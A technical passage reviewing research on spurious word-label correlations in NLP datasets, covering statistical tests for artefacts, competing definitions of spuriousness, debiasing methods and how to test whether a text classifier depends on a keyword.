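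A recent experiment suggests that chance associations can be very common. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI models search for patterns in the behaviour of other language models and image generators, such as how often a request for a picture of a cat in a kitchen produces an orange cat. With several existing search methods, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. They then used half of the available queries for the search and the other half to test its results. This lowered the share of false patterns to about the 10% target, but it also lowered the number of true patterns found by 36% on average, because fewer queries were left for the search.

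Their correction works no matter how the tests are related. It converts each p-value into an e-value, which is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against chance. If the pattern isn't real, the expected payout is at most one dollar. One conversion is 0.5 / √p, which turns a p-value of 0.0001 into an e-value of 50. With 20 candidates and a target of 10%, the correction accepts the top k patterns if k times the smallest e-value among them is at least 20 / 0.1 = 200. Four patterns with e-values of 50 would pass, but three would not.

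This version requires the researcher to fix a maximum number of candidates in advance. Madras and colleagues also developed DISCO, which doesn't have this requirement and found more true patterns at the same target. It is unrelated to the DISCO of Zhang and colleagues. The error rates show how badly a search can go wrong when nobody tests its results on new data. They come from open-ended searches by AI models, so they don't measure how many keyword rules are false.

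A shuffled-label baseline estimates how many rules a whole extraction procedure produces by chance, even if no formula exists for some of its steps. We randomly reassign the classifier's outputs among the texts and run the extraction again. The texts stay the same, so words that occur together still do, but any link between words and outputs is now accidental. If the real outputs produce 300 rules and the shuffled ones produce 60 on average, roughly 60 of the 300 are probably chance patterns. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* (2009) describes the general method of comparing real data with randomised data.

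For stricter control, we can record the best score in each shuffled run and keep only the real rules that beat, say, 99% of these scores. Hämäläinen and Webb note that this method automatically accounts for related patterns, which makes it more powerful than Bonferroni. But it requires repeating the search many times, which is often impractical for large searches.

### Chance patterns that the classifier has learned

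A classifier can learn a chance pattern from its training texts. A rule based on such a pattern describes the classifier accurately, even though the pattern is useless for predicting correct labels.

Suppose "lopsided" occurs in five training reviews, all negative by chance. One classifier has learned to treat the word as negative, while another ignores it and labels the five reviews negative because of other words. An extraction method that only counts outputs on the training texts will produce the rule "lopsided → negative" for both. Testing on new texts can distinguish the two classifiers, as the invented figures below show.

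| Share negative | Classifier that learned the word | Classifier that ignores the word |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, five training texts | 100% | 100% |
| Classifier's outputs, five training texts | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, 200 new texts with "lopsided" | 50% | 50% |
| Classifier's outputs, 200 new texts with "lopsided" | 80% | 50% |

The rule is wrong for the classifier that ignores the word, because the extraction method added the noise, but it correctly describes a fault in the one that uses it. If we tested the rule only against the correct labels of new texts, we would discard it in both cases and miss the fault.

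Neural networks can memorise noise. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes networks trained on images whose labels had all been replaced with random ones. The networks learned to reproduce these labels perfectly, but their accuracy on new images was no better than guessing.

Networks can also learn a specific chance pattern from very few examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class. They then measured how often adding the pattern to test images raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. With a pattern of strong random noise, this rate increased significantly after just three examples among 50,000 or more, for all three datasets and both classes they tried. Smaller patterns generally had less effect.

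Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. This result is for images, but a text classifier might learn a rare word at least as easily, because many text classifiers have separate parameters for each word.

Pretrained language models seem more resistant at first. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), wrong training labels had little effect on BERT for a long stretch of training. BERT then quickly began to memorise them, and its performance on other data got worse. The study attributes the early resistance to BERT's pretraining. How much noise a text classifier has memorised may therefore depend on when training stopped.

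Shuffling the outputs of a finished classifier before extracting rules measures noise from the extraction. Shuffling the training labels and then training a new classifier can overstate that noise, because the new classifier may memorise the shuffled labels. Rules extracted from it could then be accurate descriptions of what it memorised rather than noise from the extraction.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) used the retraining version to test methods that highlight the important parts of an image. It trained networks on shuffled labels until they reproduced more than 95% of those labels, then compared the explanations with those for networks trained on the true labels. Some methods highlighted much of the object even for a network trained on shuffled labels, so an analyst could have mistaken the result for a legitimate explanation.

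A good method should give clearly different explanations for the two networks. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, says researchers could extend the test to any type of explanation, given a suitable similarity measure. For keyword rules, we could compare the two rule lists. If "the → positive" appears in both, it probably comes from the texts or the extraction method rather than anything the classifier learned about the labels.

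### A test for each word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistical test to find words whose link with a correct label is stronger than chance:

z = (p̂ − p0) / √( p0 × (1 − p0) / n )

Here p̂ is the word's label precision, p0 is the precision we would expect if the word and label were unrelated, and n is the number of times the word occurs. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. If a word occurs 100 times in a collection with two equally common labels, and 60 of those occurrences are in positive texts, z is (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.05 = 2.

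With 20,000 words and a Bonferroni correction at an overall level of 0.01, z must exceed about 4.89 for a word's association with a label to be significant. A rare word therefore needs much higher label precision than a common one to reach significance.

| Occurrences | Label precision needed |
|---|---|
| 25 | 99% |
| 100 | 74% |
| 400 | 62% |
| 2,500 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 52% |

A word seen 25 times passes the test only if it has the same label every time, because 24 out of 25 (96%) is not enough. With equally common labels, PMI ranks words by label precision alone. It would rank a word that has the same label all 25 times far above one with 55% precision over 2,500 occurrences, although both only just pass the test.

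Comparing precision with p0 is especially important when one label is more common. If 95% of texts are positive, a word with 90% precision for "positive" lowers the probability that a text is positive, but it would still pass an 80% precision threshold. Hämäläinen and Webb cite a well-known dataset in which a search based only on support and precision ranked more than 197 million such rules at the top.

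In *CKBP v2*, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) applied Gardner and colleagues' test to a set of commonsense statements, only about 22% of which are labeled "plausible". They tested 3,852 words, which requires a z of about 4.6. A word seen 100 times counts as a sign of "plausible" if 41% of its statements have that label, but it counts as a sign of "implausible" only if 97% are labeled "implausible". By this formula, a word seen fewer than about 75 times can't count as a sign of "implausible" even if all its statements have that label.

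The test treats every occurrence of a word as independent, but Gardner and colleagues count a word twice if it appears twice in the same text. Both occurrences have the same label, so in long reviews, counting both would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

We also can't tell from a high z where the association comes from. Gardner and colleagues argue that in language understanding tasks every link between a single word and a label is spurious. But when they tested whether phrases attach to a verb or a noun, as in "ate spaghetti with forks" and "ate spaghetti with meatballs", they made an exception for pairs such as "have" and "of". A phrase with "of" almost never attaches to "have", so this link comes from English grammar, not from data collection.

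### How biased collection creates an artefact

Gardner and colleagues also show how a small bias in collecting texts leads to a stable association. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative texts. A person draws texts at random, but if a negative text contains "amazing", the person rejects that text with probability r and draws again.

Among the texts with "amazing", half are positive and the collector keeps them all. The other half are negative, and the collector keeps only a share 1 − r of them. The share of positive texts among those that remain is:

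p = (1/2) / [ 1/2 + (1/2) × (1 − r) ] = 1 / (2 − r)

The replacement texts go through the same process, so they don't change this share. With no bias, r is 0 and p is 0.5. If the person rejects one in five negative texts, r is 0.2 and p is 1/1.8 = 0.556. For example, of 1,000 texts with "amazing", the person would keep all 500 positive ones and 400 of the 500 negative ones.

Gardner and colleagues use the model because it produces the same kind of result as many human biases, such as a habit of using certain words for certain labels. They don't claim that it describes how people really choose texts.

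To find out when the test will detect this bias, we set the expected deviation equal to the deviation it requires:

0.0556 = 4.89 / (2√n), so n ≈ 1,900

At 1,900 occurrences, the word has about an even chance of passing, because its observed precision will fall below 0.556 about half the time. It needs about 3,100 occurrences for a 90% chance.

This last figure depends on the variance of the observed precision. The ordinary formula is p(1 − p)/n, which here equals (1 − r) / [(2 − r)² × n]. *Competency Problems* squares the factor (1 − r)/(2 − r)², which appears to be a mistake, since it gives a quarter of the correct variance when r = 0. The paper's argument still holds, because the test uses the ordinary formula and both versions shrink as n grows.

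More data therefore has opposite effects on chance patterns and artefacts. The table compares the typical deviation of an unbiased word with the average z of a word with r = 0.2.

| Occurrences | Typical chance deviation from 50% | Average z of the biased word |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 percentage points | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 11.1 |

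An unbiased word moves closer to 50% as the collection grows, while the biased word stays near 55.6% and becomes easier to detect. A small dataset may have few words that pass the test because it is too small for the test to detect its artefacts. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer such words in a random 24% of a large dataset than in the whole, even though the same people wrote both.

### The habits of crowd workers

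That dataset was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). To create it, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction).

In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It got 67% of the labels right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label, although a sentence alone shouldn't be enough to determine whether it follows from its caption. For MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it got 52% to 54% right, compared with 35%.

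They traced much of this to shortcuts that workers probably used to write quickly. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", or deleted words from the caption. For neutral sentences, they added details missing from the caption, such as "tall", "sad" or a purpose. For contradictions, they used negation and mentioned activities that rule out most others, such as sleeping. "Cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

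The workers' instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example caption described two dogs running through a field. The example of entailment mentioned "animals outdoors", the neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction put the pets on a couch. "Outdoors" became one of the strongest signs of entailment. This explanation is plausible, but Gururangan and colleagues had no comparison group of workers who saw a different example.

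They also tested three of the best models of the time, which did see the captions. These models correctly labelled 92% to 93% of the sentences that the simple classifier had got right, but only 69% to 73% of the rest. This suggests that the models were using the same clues, although some of the difference may arise because sentences without obvious clues could also be harder in other ways.

### Common words with weak links

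Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, with p0 set to 1/3 because there are three labels. They found many more associations than a PMI ranking would suggest. "Nobody" stands out by either measure because it almost always appears in contradictions. But the words with the highest z for "neutral" were "for" and "to", and the highest for "entailment" was "there". Words this frequent can pass the test with only a small deviation from p0. For example, a word seen 10,000 times passes if 36% of its examples have one label.

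Crowd workers' habit of stating a purpose may explain why "to" and "for" appear in a rule list, since a stated purpose often begins with one of these words. A reader who didn't know this would probably dismiss them as noise.

Words that look more meaningful can have much weaker support. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) lists the most common words with a label precision of at least 80% in about a third of SNLI. "Nobody" appears 592 times with a precision of 93% for contradiction, which gives a z of about 31. "Consuming" has a precision of 80% for entailment but appears only ten times, so its z is about 3.1, well below the 5 or so that testing 28,000 words requires.

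Gardner and colleagues then tested whether models had learned these associations. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, excluding words that appeared fewer than 20 times. They gave a model each word by itself, once in place of the caption and once in place of the worker's sentence, and averaged the two probabilities for the label. The table shows how much higher the average was for the high-z words than for the low-z words.

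| Dataset and label | Difference in predicted probability |
|---|---|
| RTE, entailment | 2.2 percentage points |
| SNLI, entailment | 14.7 points |
| SNLI, neutral | 7.9 points |
| SNLI, contradiction | 12.5 points |

RTE, another inference dataset, has about a hundredth as much data as SNLI. Gardner and colleagues think its size explains the smaller difference, but they also used a different model for RTE.

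The results are good evidence that the SNLI model learned some of the associations. They are weaker evidence about any particular word, because an average over 50 words could come from large effects for a few of them. A single word on its own is also a very unusual input, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that the model may respond differently to the same word in a sentence.

### Artefacts in text written by language models

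Many developers now have language models write training data instead of paying crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak gave three models from 2023 (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) nearly the same instructions that the SNLI workers received. They then trained BERT on the new sentences without the captions, and it got 86% to 96% of the labels right, compared with 72% for the sentences written by people.

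The models repeated themselves far more than the crowd workers did. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, usually when writing a contradiction. A simple classifier with only ten words as input got more than 60% of labels right on each model's text, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

Some patterns in GPT-4's text matched those in human writing. "To" and "for" again indicated a neutral sentence, with precisions of 85% and 89%. A BERT classifier trained on the human sentences scored higher on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on new human ones (72%).

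The example in the instructions also affected Llama's wording. "Someone" appeared 4,092 times in its text, almost always in neutral sentences, and the neutral example contained the same word. This makes it more likely that the example influenced the crowd workers too. Proebsting and Poliak deliberately used unfiltered text, so datasets that are checked and filtered may have fewer artefacts. Newer models may also write more varied text.

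### Removing artefacts

Deleting the suspicious examples can create new artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if we remove every contradiction containing "no", the word will appear only in neutral and entailed sentences, which makes it a sign against contradiction.

A less direct method worked better in Gardner and colleagues' analysis. They compared a random sample of SNLI examples with examples that earlier researchers had classified as "ambiguous" for a model during training. The ambiguous examples had far fewer words that passed the test. The two samples were the same size, so a lack of data can't explain the difference.

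Another option is to have people edit existing texts and relabel them. Gardner and colleagues show that under strong assumptions, this removes an association if the edits change the label half the time. Suppose 60% of the texts with "amazing" are positive. If the edits leave the word in place and flip half of the labels at random, 50% of the edited texts will be positive. If they flip every label, 40% will be positive, so "amazing" will become a sign of a negative text.

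The assumptions are unrealistic, because people choose which words to edit with the label in mind. Still, the results for two edited datasets fit the theory. In the dataset of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the label 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no words in the edited questions passed the test. In the dataset of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews deviated from chance about as much as the originals.

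## When a word's link to a label counts as spurious

People use "amazing" mostly for praise, so the word is associated with positive labels in almost any collection of film reviews. Collecting more reviews won't remove this link, and it doesn't come from the habits of crowd workers. Researchers still disagree about whether the link is spurious because they use at least three definitions, and the same rule can count as spurious under one but not another.

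### No single word should predict the label

Gardner and colleagues regard even "amazing → positive" as spurious. Their statistical test for artefacts assumes that in a task that tests language understanding, no single word gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means:

p(label | word) = 0.5 for every word

They call such a task a competency problem, because people competent in a language can understand essentially any well-formed sentence in it. Their argument has four steps:

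1. Understanding a text means combining many pieces of meaning, each of which reveals little about the meaning of the whole.
2. "Amazing" can appear in negated, sarcastic or metaphorical sentences. A competent speaker knows this and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.
3. If "amazing" predicts the label anyway, the reason is how often people use it in each kind of review. That is a fact about word frequency, not about how words combine.
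4. A model can therefore score well without learning how words combine, so a test of understanding must remove every link between a single word and a label.

The conclusion applies only to tests of understanding. Gardner and colleagues accept that a film review containing "amazing" is probably positive, and that this link helps a system that only has to classify film reviews accurately.

The third step is the easiest to dispute. People use "amazing" for praise because of what it means, so its frequency in positive reviews is partly a fact about language. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, call it a genuine feature, unlike "cat", which is a sign of contradiction in SNLI. They add that a genuine feature can still mislead a model, for example when the writer is sarcastic.

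It is also unclear why the definition should stop at single words. Gardner and colleagues admit that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. Schwartz and Stanovsky show why the choice matters with four training texts:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model that has learned English can fit these texts, but so can one that has only memorised the four phrases. The memorising model will label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it has no basis for labelling "good" on its own.

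Balancing the phrases too would mean adding a copy of each text with the opposite label, which would leave a classifier nothing to learn. The same happens in any collection once we balance every combination of words up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing could remove all the misleading links and keep enough of the useful ones.

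Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing every link is desirable. Writers leave much unsaid, so readers need default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. However, a model can rely on its defaults too much. They gave a RoBERTa model trained on film sentences an ambiguous remark in which someone said that, to their "great surprise", a film was different from what they had expected. The model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three explanation methods all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. They acknowledge that one sentence can't show how common this is. They would prefer a model to decline to answer in such cases or request more context.

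### Whether the label would change with the word

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) starts from two differences between "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" keeps the sentence positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. We can also easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism.

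This suggests a causal definition, under which a link is spurious if the word is correlated with the label but changing the word would not change the label. Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that a link can be spurious under this definition but not under Gardner and colleagues', and vice versa.

Every sentence in the grammar has three parts, such as "the pizza", "turned out to be" and "crispy and delicious". The sentiment depends only on the second and third parts. A number α between −1 and 1 controls how often each food appears with each sentiment:

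| Share of sentences | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α is 0.6, the shares for pizza are 40% and 10%, so "pizza → positive" has a label precision of 80%. Yet replacing "the pizza" with "the sushi" never changes the label. A word can therefore be strongly correlated with a label that doesn't depend on it. This link is fragile because α could easily be negative among another restaurant's customers.

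The other two parts of the sentence provide the opposite case. With probability β₊, a positive sentence combines a plain verb with praise ("was delicious"), and otherwise a negated verb with criticism ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative sentence has the form "was disappointing" with probability β₋, and otherwise "wasn't delicious".

If β₊ and β₋ are both one half, the four forms are equally common. "Delicious" and "wasn't" then each appear equally often in positive and negative sentences. No single word predicts the sentiment, so the data meet Gardner and colleagues' standard. But changing "was" to "wasn't" always flips the label, and so does changing "delicious" to "disappointing", so the label can depend on a word that has no correlation with it.

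This balance is easy to upset. Suppose people negate praise more often than criticism, so that β₊ is 0.9 and β₋ is 0.7. Praise then appears in 90% of positive sentences and 30% of negative ones:

p(positive | praise) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

A negated verb appears in 30% of negative sentences and 10% of positive ones, so it predicts "negative" with the same precision, 75%, even though nobody collected these sentences in a biased way. In the toy grammar, Gardner and colleagues' standard holds for every part of the sentence only if α is 0 and both β values equal one half. A larger grammar adds more such conditions.

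Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word in real text correlates somewhat with the label, so correlation alone can't identify the harmful links. He recommends focusing on words that correlate with the label even though the label doesn't depend on them. Finding these requires domain knowledge, for instance that the sentiment of a film review shouldn't depend on who acted in the film.

The causal definition treats "wasn't" and "delicious" alike, since changing either flips the label. Many researchers are more suspicious of a link between negation and a label than one between "delicious" and praise, but Eisenstein points out that neither definition justifies this difference. He suggests that looking at many tasks together, and preferring words that directly inform only a few labels, might justify it.

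It can also be unclear what it means for an edit to change the label. The labels in the Yelp data are customers' star ratings, which editing a review afterwards wouldn't change, so we have to imagine a reader labelling the edited text instead. Eisenstein treats the text as the cause of the label for simplicity, but notes that the direction of causation is often debatable.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that the causal direction between text and label affects how a classifier should be trained. The goal is a classifier whose predictions stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as a film's genre. If the reviewer's rating shapes the text, the predictions of such a classifier must be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating. If the text shapes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is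 helpful, the predictions may instead need to be independent of genre across all reviews. Training a classifier to meet the wrong condition can fail to remove the unwanted dependence or discard useful information.

### Necessary words and sufficient words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities instead of asking only whether the label would change. The probability of necessity applies to texts that contain the word and have the rule's label. The probability of sufficiency applies to texts that lack the word and have a different label.

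necessity = P( replacing the word would change the label )

sufficiency = P( putting the word in would produce the rule's label )

In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", replacing "Spielberg" with any other director's name leaves the sentence positive, and adding "Spielberg" to a negative review doesn't make it positive. Joshi and colleagues call the name irrelevant because it has low necessity and low sufficiency. The word "not" can have high necessity but low sufficiency. If one sentence describes a sum growing over time, a second sentence in which the sum "will not grow" contradicts it. We can't determine that label without knowing whether the word before "grow" is "not", but adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence often won't produce a contradiction.

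Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as 1 minus its sufficiency. This makes almost every word spurious, because context can override any of them. They accept that the definition may be too strict for language tasks, and suggest treating a feature as non-spurious in practice if its sufficiency is high. The sentence "the movie is brilliant" has high sufficiency, for example, because adding it to a neutral review would probably make the review positive. The more useful part of their account is necessity, which separates words that a good classifier should ignore from words that it should use together with others.

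To estimate necessity, they had a language model replace the feature in 20 sampled examples, then relabelled the results themselves. Necessity was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap (the second sentence reusing words from the first) and 0 for punctuation. A sample this small is enough to distinguish 0.7 from 0, but not 0.8 from 0.7.

Both probabilities are averages over texts, so they depend on how long the reviews are. Suppose a long review praises a film in twelve ways. Replacing "amazing" with a neutral word leaves the review positive, and adding "amazing" to an equally long complaint leaves the complaint negative. In a collection of such reviews, "amazing" would have low necessity and low sufficiency, putting it in the same category as "Spielberg".

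Judging relevance by single cases instead of averages leads to the opposite problem. Joshi and colleagues give the example "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", whose sentiment would change if "Titanic" were replaced with the title of a terrible film. If one such case were enough, almost every word would count as relevant. Judging relevance therefore requires deciding which texts and replacements matter, as Eisenstein's conclusion about domain knowledge suggests.

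The table applies the three definitions to four rules. The last rule comes from natural language inference, and the others from sentiment.

| Rule | Does the word alone predict the label? (spurious if so) | Would changing the word change the label? (spurious if not) | Necessity and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing → positive" | Yes, so spurious | Often in short reviews, so not spurious | Necessity falls as reviews get longer; not sufficient |
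| "not → negative" | Usually, so spurious | Often, so not spurious | Necessary but not sufficient |
| "Titanic → positive" | Yes, if most reviews of famous films are positive, so spurious | Rarely, so spurious | Neither, so irrelevant |
| "never → contradiction" | Yes, so spurious | Often, so not spurious | Necessary but not sufficient |

Only "Titanic" counts as spurious under every definition. A link can also be partly legitimate. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava report an odds ratio of 2.86 between "never" and contradiction in MultiNLI, which reflects both the word's meaning and the crowd workers' habits. Joshi and colleagues note that these two causes often operate together. A classifier trained on these data would be right to use "never" but would probably give it too much weight.

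### Planting an irrelevant feature

Joshi and colleagues tested whether the distinction matters for training. They created an irrelevant feature to compare with lexical overlap by adding or deleting "!!" at the end of the second sentence in MultiNLI examples. A quarter of the examples ended with "!!", and 90% of those had the label "neutral".

They first looked at data balancing. They divided examples into those with and without "!!" and dropped some from each group until all labels were equally common within it. They did the same for pairs with high overlap, where the first sentence contained more than 80% of the words in the second, and pairs with low overlap, where it contained less than 20%. Then they trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on both.

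Accuracy was similar in both groups for "!!" but varied widely for overlap. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially on entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in their training data. Joshi and colleagues think the two groups require different knowledge. A model may only need to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week" to label a high-overlap pair, but it may need to know that northern Canada is cold to label a low-overlap one.

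This is a clear demonstration for "!!", but planting the feature made the test easier, because examples with "!!" were otherwise much like those without it. Reviews that mention "Titanic" differ from other reviews in many ways, so a model trained only on them might do badly on the rest even though the title is irrelevant. Joshi and colleagues assume that an irrelevant feature is independent of the other words that matter, and they acknowledge that this isn't true of language in general.

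Balancing also doesn't remove a necessary feature from a model's internal representations. Joshi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect each feature from these representations, and gave higher scores to features that were easier to detect.

| Training method | "!!" | Lexical overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.6 | 3.5 |
| Dropping examples to balance the labels | 10.2 | 3.6 |
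| Product of experts | 42.9 | 4.2 |
| Debiased focal loss | 48.5 | 3.9 |

The last two methods keep all the examples but give less weight to those a model could solve from the suspect feature alone. Overlap stayed as easy to detect or became easier, which makes sense if the model combines it with other information. Joshi and colleagues conclude that an irrelevant feature, by contrast, becomes harder to detect. It did when they dropped examples, but product of experts made little difference and debiased focal loss slightly raised the detection score. Even after they dropped examples, the linear classifier detected "!!" with 97.7% accuracy.

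Another approach is to remove the feature from the representation, the list of numbers that the model computes for each text. Joshi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect the feature, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated this hundreds of times. Removing "!!" had no significant effect on accuracy. When overlap became hard to detect, after about 300 rounds, accuracy dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs that weren't entailments, and less across all pairs. Removing negation eventually caused a sudden drop too, so deleting every trace of "not" from a classifier because it appears in a rule list may make the classifier worse.

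### Two tests of the same feature

It is also harder to test whether a model relies too much on a necessary feature. We can replace an irrelevant word such as "Titanic" and check that the prediction stays the same. But if we replace "not", the prediction should often change, so a change isn't evidence of a fault. We have to keep the feature and vary the rest of the text instead, which introduces new words and constructions.

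Joshi and colleagues compared two tests of this kind for lexical overlap. One was HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The other used the high-overlap pairs from MultiNLI's development data.

| Accuracy (%) | HANS, entailment | HANS, not entailment | MultiNLI, entailment | MultiNLI, not entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
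| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

A model that treated high overlap as proof of entailment would score 0% on high-overlap pairs that aren't entailments. RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of these pairs right on HANS, which suggests that it relies heavily on overlap there, but 93.6% on MultiNLI, which suggests that it relies on overlap very little. Some of the model's errors on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar, because HANS contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and sentences beginning with "Probably".

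Unfamiliar grammar is probably not the whole explanation. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa with a method that discourages reliance on patterns such as overlap and negation. Overall accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.6% for RoBERTa. The method did not train the models on the grammar of HANS, so the gains suggest that reliance on these patterns caused part of the original problem.

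### How the verdict depends on purpose

A correlation can be spurious in the causal sense and still be useful. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so bright nights help predict tides even though the light doesn't move the water. Bell and Wang (2024) use this example in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, a review of 287 papers. Only 12 relied on a causal definition of "spurious". More often, researchers judged a correlation by whether it holds in new data (126 papers), whether it is relevant to the task (104), whether it is harmful (80) or whether a person would use it (53). Some papers used several of these criteria.

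If the purpose is to classify more texts from the same source, any stable link helps. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a spurious correlation can even be perfect. In the "read more" example, using those words does no harm if the classifier only ever processes reviews from the same two websites. "Titanic → positive" is also acceptable, as long as the mix of films stays the same.

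A link that helps on familiar sources can count as spurious if the classifier must also work on new ones. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that detects diagnoses of a condition in patient records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write. The classifier learns to use formatting that identifies the hospital, and its accuracy falls on records from hospitals that weren't in the training data. A keyword rule based on a hospital's standard opening phrase would fail in the same way.

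But a link can vary in strength between sources without being spurious. Feder and colleagues note that "boring" may be a stronger sign of a negative review for books than for kitchen appliances. They don't call this link spurious, because the word directly affects the label in both cases. A classifier moved from books to appliances might need a smaller weight for "boring", while the hospital classifier should ignore the formatting.

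Bell and Wang add that no correlation holds in every possible source, and that researchers rarely specify which sources they mean. The rule "Titanic → positive" might work on another general film site but fail on a forum for people who dislike blockbusters. Anyone who calls the rule unreliable therefore needs to say which texts the classifier has to work on.

Gardner and colleagues' strict standard makes more sense for testing understanding. If "amazing" nearly always appears in examples labeled "positive", the test can't distinguish a model that follows the whole sentence from one that looks for a single word. The test's designer can balance the word across the labels without claiming that a review classifier in practical use should ignore it.

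Schwartz and Stanovsky generally want models to keep default assumptions, but they make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between professions and gender. Using such a link might make a model more accurate but still harm people.

### Relevance and dependence

The three definitions of spuriousness concern the word and the correct label, not the classifier. Necessity and sufficiency can also describe a classifier if we count changes in its output instead of changes in the correct label. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) does this for hate speech detectors. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be necessary for the output "hateful", because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. It shouldn't be sufficient, because merely mentioning women isn't hateful. Balkır and colleagues expect a detector to flag harmless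 mentions of a group if such words are sufficient for its "hateful" output, and to flag abuse aimed at objects if the words aren't necessary.

Necessity and sufficiency can rank the same words or facts differently. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured both for eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using the three factors that each model named as most important to its decision. The two rankings had correlations of only 0.18 to 0.35 when the models matched clients with financial advisers, and 0.38 to 0.87 when the models rated the risk of prompts. Calling a factor "important" to a model is therefore ambiguous unless we specify the measure.

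A keyword rule must therefore be judged separately for relevance and dependence. In the table, relevance is causal, meaning that changing the word would often change the correct label.

| | The classifier depends on the word | The classifier doesn't depend on the word |
|---|---|---|
| **The word bears on the correct label** | "not → negative", if deleting "not" from "not good" flips the output | "insipid → negative", if the classifier never learned the word |
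| **The word doesn't bear on the correct label** | "hand → positive", for the classifier of coronavirus tweets | "requested → negative", for the takeaway classifier that uses only "refund" |

"Hand → positive" is the most useful of these rules for finding faults. "Insipid → negative" is the most likely to mislead because it looks sensible. "Requested → negative" reveals nothing about how the classifier works, and removing "requested" from the training data wouldn't fix anything.

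For the rule "not → negative", we also need to check whether the classifier combines "not" with the words around it, as it should. If it outputs "negative" whenever it finds "not", it is taking a shortcut, even though the word is relevant. According to Joshi and colleagues, the fault is that the classifier ignores the other necessary words, not that it uses "not".

We can't use measures of association to place a rule in this table, because all four rules could have the same prediction precision on real texts. A rule's place can also differ between classifiers trained on the same data. Ravuru and Srivastava found three patterns associated with contradiction that BERT depended on and RoBERTa did not. Removing them changed RoBERTa's average probability for "contradiction" by less than three percentage points in each of three training runs. The patterns' link with the correct labels was the same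 for both models, so a rule based on one of them could be faithful to BERT but not to RoBERTa.

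## Testing whether the classifier depends on a keyword

Researchers can test whether a classifier depends on a keyword by adding it to texts that lack it, or removing it from texts that contain it, and running the classifier again. Adding the keyword roughly tests whether it is sufficient for the prediction, and removing it roughly tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results for the same word.

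Suppose a classifier adds up its evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a review is negative, and each complaint word adds 1.5. A review with no opinion words has log-odds of 0, which is a probability of 50%. Adding "rude" raises the probability to 82%. A long complaint with four such words, including "rude", has log-odds of 6, or 99.8%, and removing "rude" lowers this to 4.5, or 98.9%. The same word with the same weight changes the probability by 32 percentage points in the first review and by less than one point in the second.

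### Putting a phrase into undecided texts

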